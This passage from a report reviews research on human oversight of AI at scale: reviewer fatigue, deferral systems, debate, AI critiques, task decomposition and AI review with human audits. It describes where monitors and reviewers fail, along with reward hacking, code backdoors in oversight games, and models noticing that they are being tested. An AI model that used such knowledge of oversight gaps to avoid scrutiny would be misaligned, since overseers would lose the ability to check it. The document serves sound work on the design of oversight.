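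The standard rule has no limit on workload. A person who was better than the AI at everything would receive every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a system called DeCCaF, designed for teams of fraud analysts:

1. A model estimates the chance that each flagged bank-account application is fraudulent.
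2. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. It can learn this from records in which only one analyst reviewed each application, as is normal in a fraud team.
3. Optimisation software assigns a whole batch of applications at once, aiming for the lowest expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's quota.

In tests with nine simulated analysts, the deferral method DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with an earlier method. In one of the six scenarios, it did no better than assigning cases at random. The simulated analysts never tired, and each of them, like the AI, had to take about a tenth of the cases. The tests therefore show how to divide a fixed workload among people, but not how large that workload should be.

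Alves and colleagues point out that in a real team, the system could give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's results look worse at an appraisal. They suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and the system can keep learning how each one performs.

### Deferring to people who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for reviewer fatigue. It counts the cases a person has handled and models their accuracy as rising briefly while they warm up, then falling along an S-shaped curve. Giving the person an easy case now may make them less accurate on a hard one later. FALCON therefore learns which images to send by trial and error over whole sessions of 100 or 200 images, within upper and lower limits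 on how many go to the person.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images and averaged its accuracy over different ways of splitting the work between the AI and the person. FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. On one set, it led by 5 points when the simulated person tired quickly and by 0.8 when they hardly tired.

Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did better than competing methods, but the test applied that curve to a simulated reader of colon tissue images. They acknowledge that they ran no trials with people and that their model treats every case as equally tiring.

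Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy tends to change over a session, so it doesn't need a fatigue curve chosen in advance. It updates its estimate when feedback shows whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it with the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In their main simulations, most of the benefit came from accounting for how far into the session the person was. Withholding all feedback about recent decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

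Recorded answers are more realistic than an invented curve, but they don't change with the workload the system assigns. The three people had labelled all 200 of their photographs in the original session, and they might have tired less if the system had sent them only half. In a further test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's working week and deliberately exaggerated the changes in accuracy, so those gains don't show what a hospital could expect.

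When a reviewer tires, these systems hand more cases to the AI. That makes sense if the AI is usually right and the aim is the most accurate decision on each case, but less sense if the reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes, because those mistakes go through while the reviewer rests. Mou and colleagues warn that their system could reduce human oversight in this way, and want experts to keep the power to override it. They also note that a system that rarely sends cases to the reviewer can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

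### Choosing which cases to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper by economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), develops an approach that needs no model of how people think or tire. It uses a sufficient statistic, a measured quantity that is enough by itself to choose the best policy. Suppose people classify statements as true or false, and an AI gives a probability $x$ that a statement is true. The sufficient statistic, $V(x)$, is the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing that probability.

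An AI that decides alone will be right with probability $x$ if it answers "true" and $1-x$ if it answers "false". The organisation should therefore automate a case when

$$\max(x,\,1-x)>V(x)$$

The probabilities must be accurate, so that about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance of being true are true. The approach also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the organisation automates.

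Agarwal and colleagues first measured $V(x)$ with 1,501 Americans, who checked 30 statements each and could search the web. GPT-4o, now an old model, estimated the probabilities without web access. When its estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, people would have done better to follow it. The best policy was to automate statements with a probability below 33% or above 69% and send people the rest.

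The researchers then tested this policy and several others on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
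| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Automating the confident cases saved more than half of the human time and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made no detectable difference. Human review added 1.6 points to the AI's own accuracy and took 20 seconds per statement. Whether the added accuracy is worth the time depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

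People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this loss of effort did little harm. A bigger problem was that people trusted their own judgement too much, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Showing them their own error rate might help more than telling them to trust the AI more, which would not have addressed their overconfidence.

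Under this policy, nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. This can maximize average accuracy and still be unacceptable where one mistake could kill someone. The MASAI breast-screening trial used triage more cautiously, with one radiologist reading even the low-risk mammograms.

Each person in the experiment also checked at most 40 statements, not counting practice ones. Someone who checked 400 in a day might be less accurate, which would lower $V(x)$ and make automation look better on more cases. An organisation planning to raise throughput would need to measure $V(x)$ at the new volume.

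### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Sending fewer cases gives reviewers time to judge each one before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this step a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. According to a summary of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such features reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. But three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

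The AI's answer can still influence people who have made their own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists moved, on average, 51% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's. An expert who had said 40% and then saw 60% would typically finish near 50%. The pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and its influence seemed stronger under time pressure. Since all of them judged first, the experiment can't show how much further they would have moved if they had seen the AI's estimate from the start.

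Recording the first judgement also lets a hospital see what the AI changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In one experiment it describes, 20 people scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were correct 69.8% of the time before they used AI and 69.2% afterwards. The final decisions alone would not have shown that accuracy had barely changed.

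The reasons for a change matter too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed a mammogram rating were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. The first reason suggests that the trainee looked at the image again.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output takes as long as a full human judgement, so it suits the cases that triage has picked out better than a whole day's queue. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's probability on uncertain statements lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points, while hiding it on every statement, with no automation, lowered accuracy by more than three. Showing the probability after people had made a first judgement might avoid some of that loss, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test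 this.

### Pauses, incentives, rotation and quotas

Other forcing functions make a reviewer stop or give a reason before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

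A pause may also do little unless the person has something specific to check. Simply making people wait didn't help them find rare targets in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in treating severe infections, recommends a "diagnostic time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. That would limit pauses to cases with a reason for doubt, but the review doesn't report how many errors they would prevent.

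Incentives can make people more willing to disagree with AI or admit uncertainty. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. In the same research, payment also made people more likely to override the advice. A reviewer paid by the case has the opposite incentive, because withholding judgement takes time and may earn nothing.

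Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise fatigue, but they don't estimate how much either would help. In the airport experiment, breaks made no difference to detection over an hour, which is a reason not to expect much from rotation within short sessions. The experiment provides little evidence about a full day of approving an agent's actions.

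A quota limits the number of cases each reviewer takes, but the remaining cases then wait or go unreviewed, as happened when U.S. Bank capped its alerts.

Naito proposes a limit on the work that enters an institution such as a patent office. The institution would estimate each submission's review time from features that software can count, such as pages and patent claims, so nobody would have to judge the content first. Submissions beyond the limit would have a waiting period.

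The argument is that AI can make the volume of work grow by a percentage each year, while hiring adds a roughly fixed number of reviewers. If the workload grows at an annual rate $g$, doubling review capacity once postpones overload by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years, or about 2.6 years when the workload grows by 30% a year. In Naito's simulation, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The simulation uses assumed growth rates, and no institution has tested the full design. Naito accepts that waiting periods would burden some applicants unfairly. Limits on how much each person can submit are easier to apply, but they won't stop the total from growing if more people submit.

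### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the law, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

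These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum review time per case. Naito argues that Article 14 rests on the assumption that reviewers have enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise AI governance in general for specifying what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can at each decision.

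A regulator could still argue that someone with a few seconds per case can't oversee a system effectively, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. An organisation could respond by showing what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload, but neither article requires it to measure this.

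## What the evidence means for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight aims to let people supervise, with limited effort, AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly. In most designs, AI prepares the case and a person gives the final verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that current designs assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

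Theoretical work uses mathematical models in which a judge's workload doesn't affect their judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as a function, $\mathcal{O}(u)$, that gives a fixed answer of 0 or 1 to each question $u$. A judge modelled this way would give the same answer to a question whether it came first or 400th that day. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) does account for human effort, but it measures that effort by the number of bits of text a judge has to inspect and treats every bit as requiring the same effort.

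That is a sensible simplification for proving theorems. But the evidence from radiology, baggage screening and patent examination suggests that a judge's chance of being right looks more like

$$a(u,\,t,\,n,\,p,\,m)$$

where $t$ is the time available, $n$ the number of cases already judged, $p$ the prevalence of errors and $m$ the form in which the case arrives. An experiment that finds judges 80% accurate with some kind of AI help has measured $a$ at one combination of these values. A company that then uses the help to raise throughput changes $t$ and $n$, and a better model changes $p$.

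### AI critiques

In the simplest design, one model criticises another's work before a person judges it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but the study used paid contractors from the same pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data, so it resembles real rating work more than most experiments do.

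CriticGPT quotes passages from a piece of code and comments on what is wrong with each. A contractor then deletes or edits these comments, adds others, and can run the code. To train the critic, contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described them, and ranked critiques of the altered code. They also tried to confirm that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

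CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors working with it caught about as many as CriticGPT by itself, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. People therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, much like the Singapore radiologists, who frequently removed AI findings and rarely added any. This design is weak against bugs the critic overlooks, because nothing in the critic's comments prompts the reviewer to look for them.

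Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, which allows fewer than ten in an eight-hour day. Even at that pace they missed many bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because contractors made too few comments, and then because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The code used to measure catch rates always contained a known bug. A reviewer who has ten minutes per case and finds a serious bug in one case out of fifty would probably do worse.

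The form of the AI's help also affects raters' accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* had raters check a chatbot's sentences. Its main comparison covered the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Some raters saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

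Raters in this study checked about 25 sentences an hour when they worked through the whole set without AI help. Their pace fell to about 14 an hour in the experiments on less certain sentences, and most of those experiments provided AI help. Harder sentences probably explain some of that drop. Raters were instructed to put quality before quantity, so the results don't show whether evidence without a verdict still works for people in a hurry, who may want the verdict most.

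### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only abandoned early research into them.

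1. The judge chose one of two statements and rated their confidence.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, one for each statement, in at most 100 words per turn.
3. The judge read the debate and chose again.

Reading the whole debate takes less than two and a half minutes at 250 words a minute. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it.

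| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges' accuracy improved after a debate but not after one-sided advice from a single adviser. Of the 92 individual judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. With the single adviser, 16 of 80 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

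The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive, because guessing would be right half the time and the margin of error with 92 judges is about ten percentage points either way. The three-judge figures look better, but Carro and colleagues formed those groups afterwards from people who had seen the same debate, and three judges need three times as much human time. Accepting only confident verdicts and sending the rest to more judges would take less time. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

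Each person judged only one debate, so fatigue and habituation had little chance to set in. Carro and colleagues also excluded people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly. Such exclusions are normal in online research, but a system that demands many quick verdicts would produce more judges like the ones they excluded.

Every debate also contained one false statement. But when people oversee a mostly reliable AI, the opposing debater will usually be attacking a correct answer. A judge who learns this from experience may stop taking the attacks seriously, just as baggage screeners become more willing to pass bags when threats are rare.

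Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to this one in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments helped people when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

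Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They found that part of the benefit probably came from people knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They want researchers to compare every oversight method with accepting the model's answer unchecked. In their own experiment, doing so would have been right three times in four and taken no human time.

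The DeepMind study also tested a one-round debate. Raters were right 64.9% of the time with the debate and 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate did not lead them to accept the AI's mistakes, but it also did not help them when the AI was right. It had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so some raters may have skipped it.

Debate can also produce training data without a human judge in each case. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that using debate in training on AI feedback reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. But AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

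### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A person who can't judge a long report may still be able to judge one citation or one calculation in it. In designs based on decomposition, AI splits the task, people judge the parts, and a rule or a model combines their verdicts.

Checking work in small parts can take a lot of time. At 2.4 minutes per sentence, one person needs 48 minutes to check every sentence of a 20-sentence answer. Splitting also makes errors rarer among the cases each reviewer sees. If one report in ten contains a single error and AI divides each report into ten parts, only one part in a hundred contains an error. If review work followed the pattern in the search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, that tenfold fall in prevalence would nearly double the share of errors missed, unless splitting also made each error easier to see. False alarms also accumulate across parts.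 A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts will raise at least one false alarm on 18% of sound ten-part reports.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) tested a version of this design on tasks such as detecting lies and spotting unsafe plans. The AI divided each question into smaller questions and answered each of those several times. If its answers to a smaller question agreed, it filled in that answer as a suggestion the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining questions, then reviewed a combined answer.

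The majority verdict of three raters was right on 64.5% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans (84.9%, down from 89.7%). The researchers didn't assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes.

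The raters often had little left to work out. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The design had become another way of asking people to approve AI answers, with the same risk of automation bias. Raters with AI help often took substantially longer, but the extra time didn't consistently make them more accurate.

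Splitting a task into smaller questions can also leave out what the task was meant to check. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which decomposition failed completely at detecting deception, because the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic and not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

Reviewers can judge each piece of evidence correctly and still reach a wrong overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a safety assessment built from many research papers. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would mislead if it were, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer who checks one paper at a time can't see that the papers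 share this assumption, however carefully they read.

Splitting review among several people may still help when no one person knows enough to judge the whole task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy from a few complete labels and many labels from people who can only rule out a wrong answer.

### AI review with human audits

In this design, an AI reviewer judges every case, and people check how well it does.

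1. The AI reviewer accepts or rejects each decision.
2. Cases on which it is unsure, or on which two AI reviewers disagree, go to a person.
3. A person also judges a random sample of the accepted cases, without seeing the AI's verdict.
4. The organisation uses the errors in that sample to estimate how many the AI reviewer misses.

Suppose AI makes a million decisions and people can carefully review 800 of them. At ten minutes each, that takes 133 hours. If a certain failure occurs in a share $p$ of decisions, the chance that a random sample of 800 includes at least one is

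$$1-(1-p)^{800}$$

| How often the failure occurs | Failures in a million decisions | Chance that 800 reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8% | 30,000 | 5,000 |

A sample of 800 decisions gives about as precise an estimate of the failure rate for a billion decisions as for a million, so rising volume weakens audits far less than it weakens case-by-case review. But at the same failure rate, a billion decisions would contain a thousand times as many failures.

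If the auditor misses 30% of the failures in the sample, the chance of finding one that occurs once in 1,000 cases drops from 55% to 43%. Finding a single failure also gives little information about the rate, since one failure in 800 reviews is consistent with anything from about one in 30,000 to one in 140. But if a failure affects 5% of decisions, the sample would include about 40 instances, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

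Finding rare failures takes targeted selection. Suppose half of the 100 rarest failures are among the 10,000 decisions with the highest risk scores. Assigning 600 of the 800 reviews to those decisions gives a 95% chance of including at least one of these 50 failures, and leaves 200 reviews for a random sample. The other 50 failures are scattered over 990,000 decisions, and the random sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

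Sending only some decisions to people depends on a score that identifies the ones the AI is likely to get wrong. In the DeepMind study, the AI's confidence did this well. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about, where the majority of unaided raters did better. Letting people decide those 280 with the AI's evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same data, so the result may be slightly too high. If each sentence had about five ratings, each additional correct verdict took roughly 80 minutes of human work.

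By those figures, the AI was also confident but wrong on about 125 sentences that no person would have seen. These make up about three-quarters of the errors left after combining human and AI verdicts. An audit would easily have revealed the problem, since 100 randomly chosen confident verdicts would include about eight mistakes.

Confidence was a much poorer guide in Shi and colleagues' harder tasks. The AI model Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, when 50% would be chance. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, and a perfect rule for choosing between its answer and the unaided raters' would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human help. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

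These experiments tested which cases to give people, not whether people can keep auditing attentively for months. The US Patent Office's random quality checks are closer to a working audit, but they track legal errors, which are common enough to measure well by sampling.

### The case for AI review

If a company's reviewers have 1,000 hours a month to check a million decisions, they can spend 3.6 seconds on each. They could instead use those hours for 800 half-hour audits, 800 half-hour reviews of disputed cases and 200 hour-long reviews of plans. A person can check very little in 3.6 seconds, so the company loses very little by automating the routine decisions.

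AI reviewers already outperform typical human reviewers on some review tasks. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. In Anthropic's approval test, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the AI classifier had missed. In models of reviewer capacity, removing well-chosen cases from a long queue can help people catch more errors.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for code, in which software runs every check that can be automated and people decide whether an agent may change a recorded decision or an agreement between parts of a system. These cases are rare compared with code changes. People also seem more engaged at this level, since Claude Code users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests.

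A plan is harder to judge than a command. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important judgements in AI safety research, such as how well a laboratory test predicts a model's behaviour in the real world, have no clear standard of success, and that people get them wrong in systematic ways. People who review plans instead of commands have more time for each case, but the cases are harder. Frequent rejections don't show that they are rejecting the right plans.

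### Shared blind spots

A human audit adds most when people and AI make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap, using a correlation that is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The correlation was 0.41 between people and an AI model, and 0.60 between two AI models from different companies.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of errors and a human auditor misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2% of errors, so the auditor would catch 80% of what the AI missed. If their misses had a correlation of 0.41, both would miss about 7% of errors, and the auditor would catch only about 30% of what the AI missed. If a second AI replaced the auditor and also missed 20% of errors, but its misses had a correlation of 0.60 with the first AI's, it would catch less than 10%. In this example, the human auditor is a better check than a second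 AI, but a much weaker one than an 80% catch rate would suggest.

Showing people the AI's work reduces their contribution further. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know how Sonnet had ranked the answers, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They may have found the same wrong answer persuasive.

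Training can make the overlap worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers reward AI for work that human reviewers approve, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers overlook. An AI reviewer trained on those approvals could learn to overlook them too. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

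### Loss of practice

People who rarely review cases may become worse at it. The DeepMind study found that practice helps. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after many had gained experience. By then, evidence from the AI no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

This suggests that people could lose skill if an organisation takes them off routine cases, but it doesn't show how quickly. It also means that help chosen for beginners can harm the same people a few months later.

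Audits give reviewers some practice, but how much depends on how many people share them. If 20 reviewers split 800 audits a month, each does about two per working day, while a team of four would do ten each. Most audited cases will be sound, so auditors would also need planted errors to learn to recognise failures. A small team would stay in practice, but the organisation would have few people who could take over if the AI reviewer broke down.

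### Checking the AI reviewer

An organisation also has to measure how often its AI reviewer misses errors. To show with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 5%, the organisation must test it on about 60 known errors, and it must catch them all. If one decision in 1,000 contains an error, finding 60 by random audit takes about 60,000 careful reviews, or 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. Planting 60 errors takes far less work, but planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones.

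Using another AI to check the AI reviewer creates the same oversight problem for the second AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The study measures the gap in ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate and 10.0% of the time in a game about backdoors hidden in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from games between AI models, so they don't include the effects of tired or hurried people.

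An organisation can avoid an endless chain of AI reviewers by having people audit the final one directly, but each audit result applies only to the version tested. If the organisation replaces the model every few months, it needs a new set of known errors each time, including some that the previous reviewer missed. It must also keep enough practised auditors to judge them.
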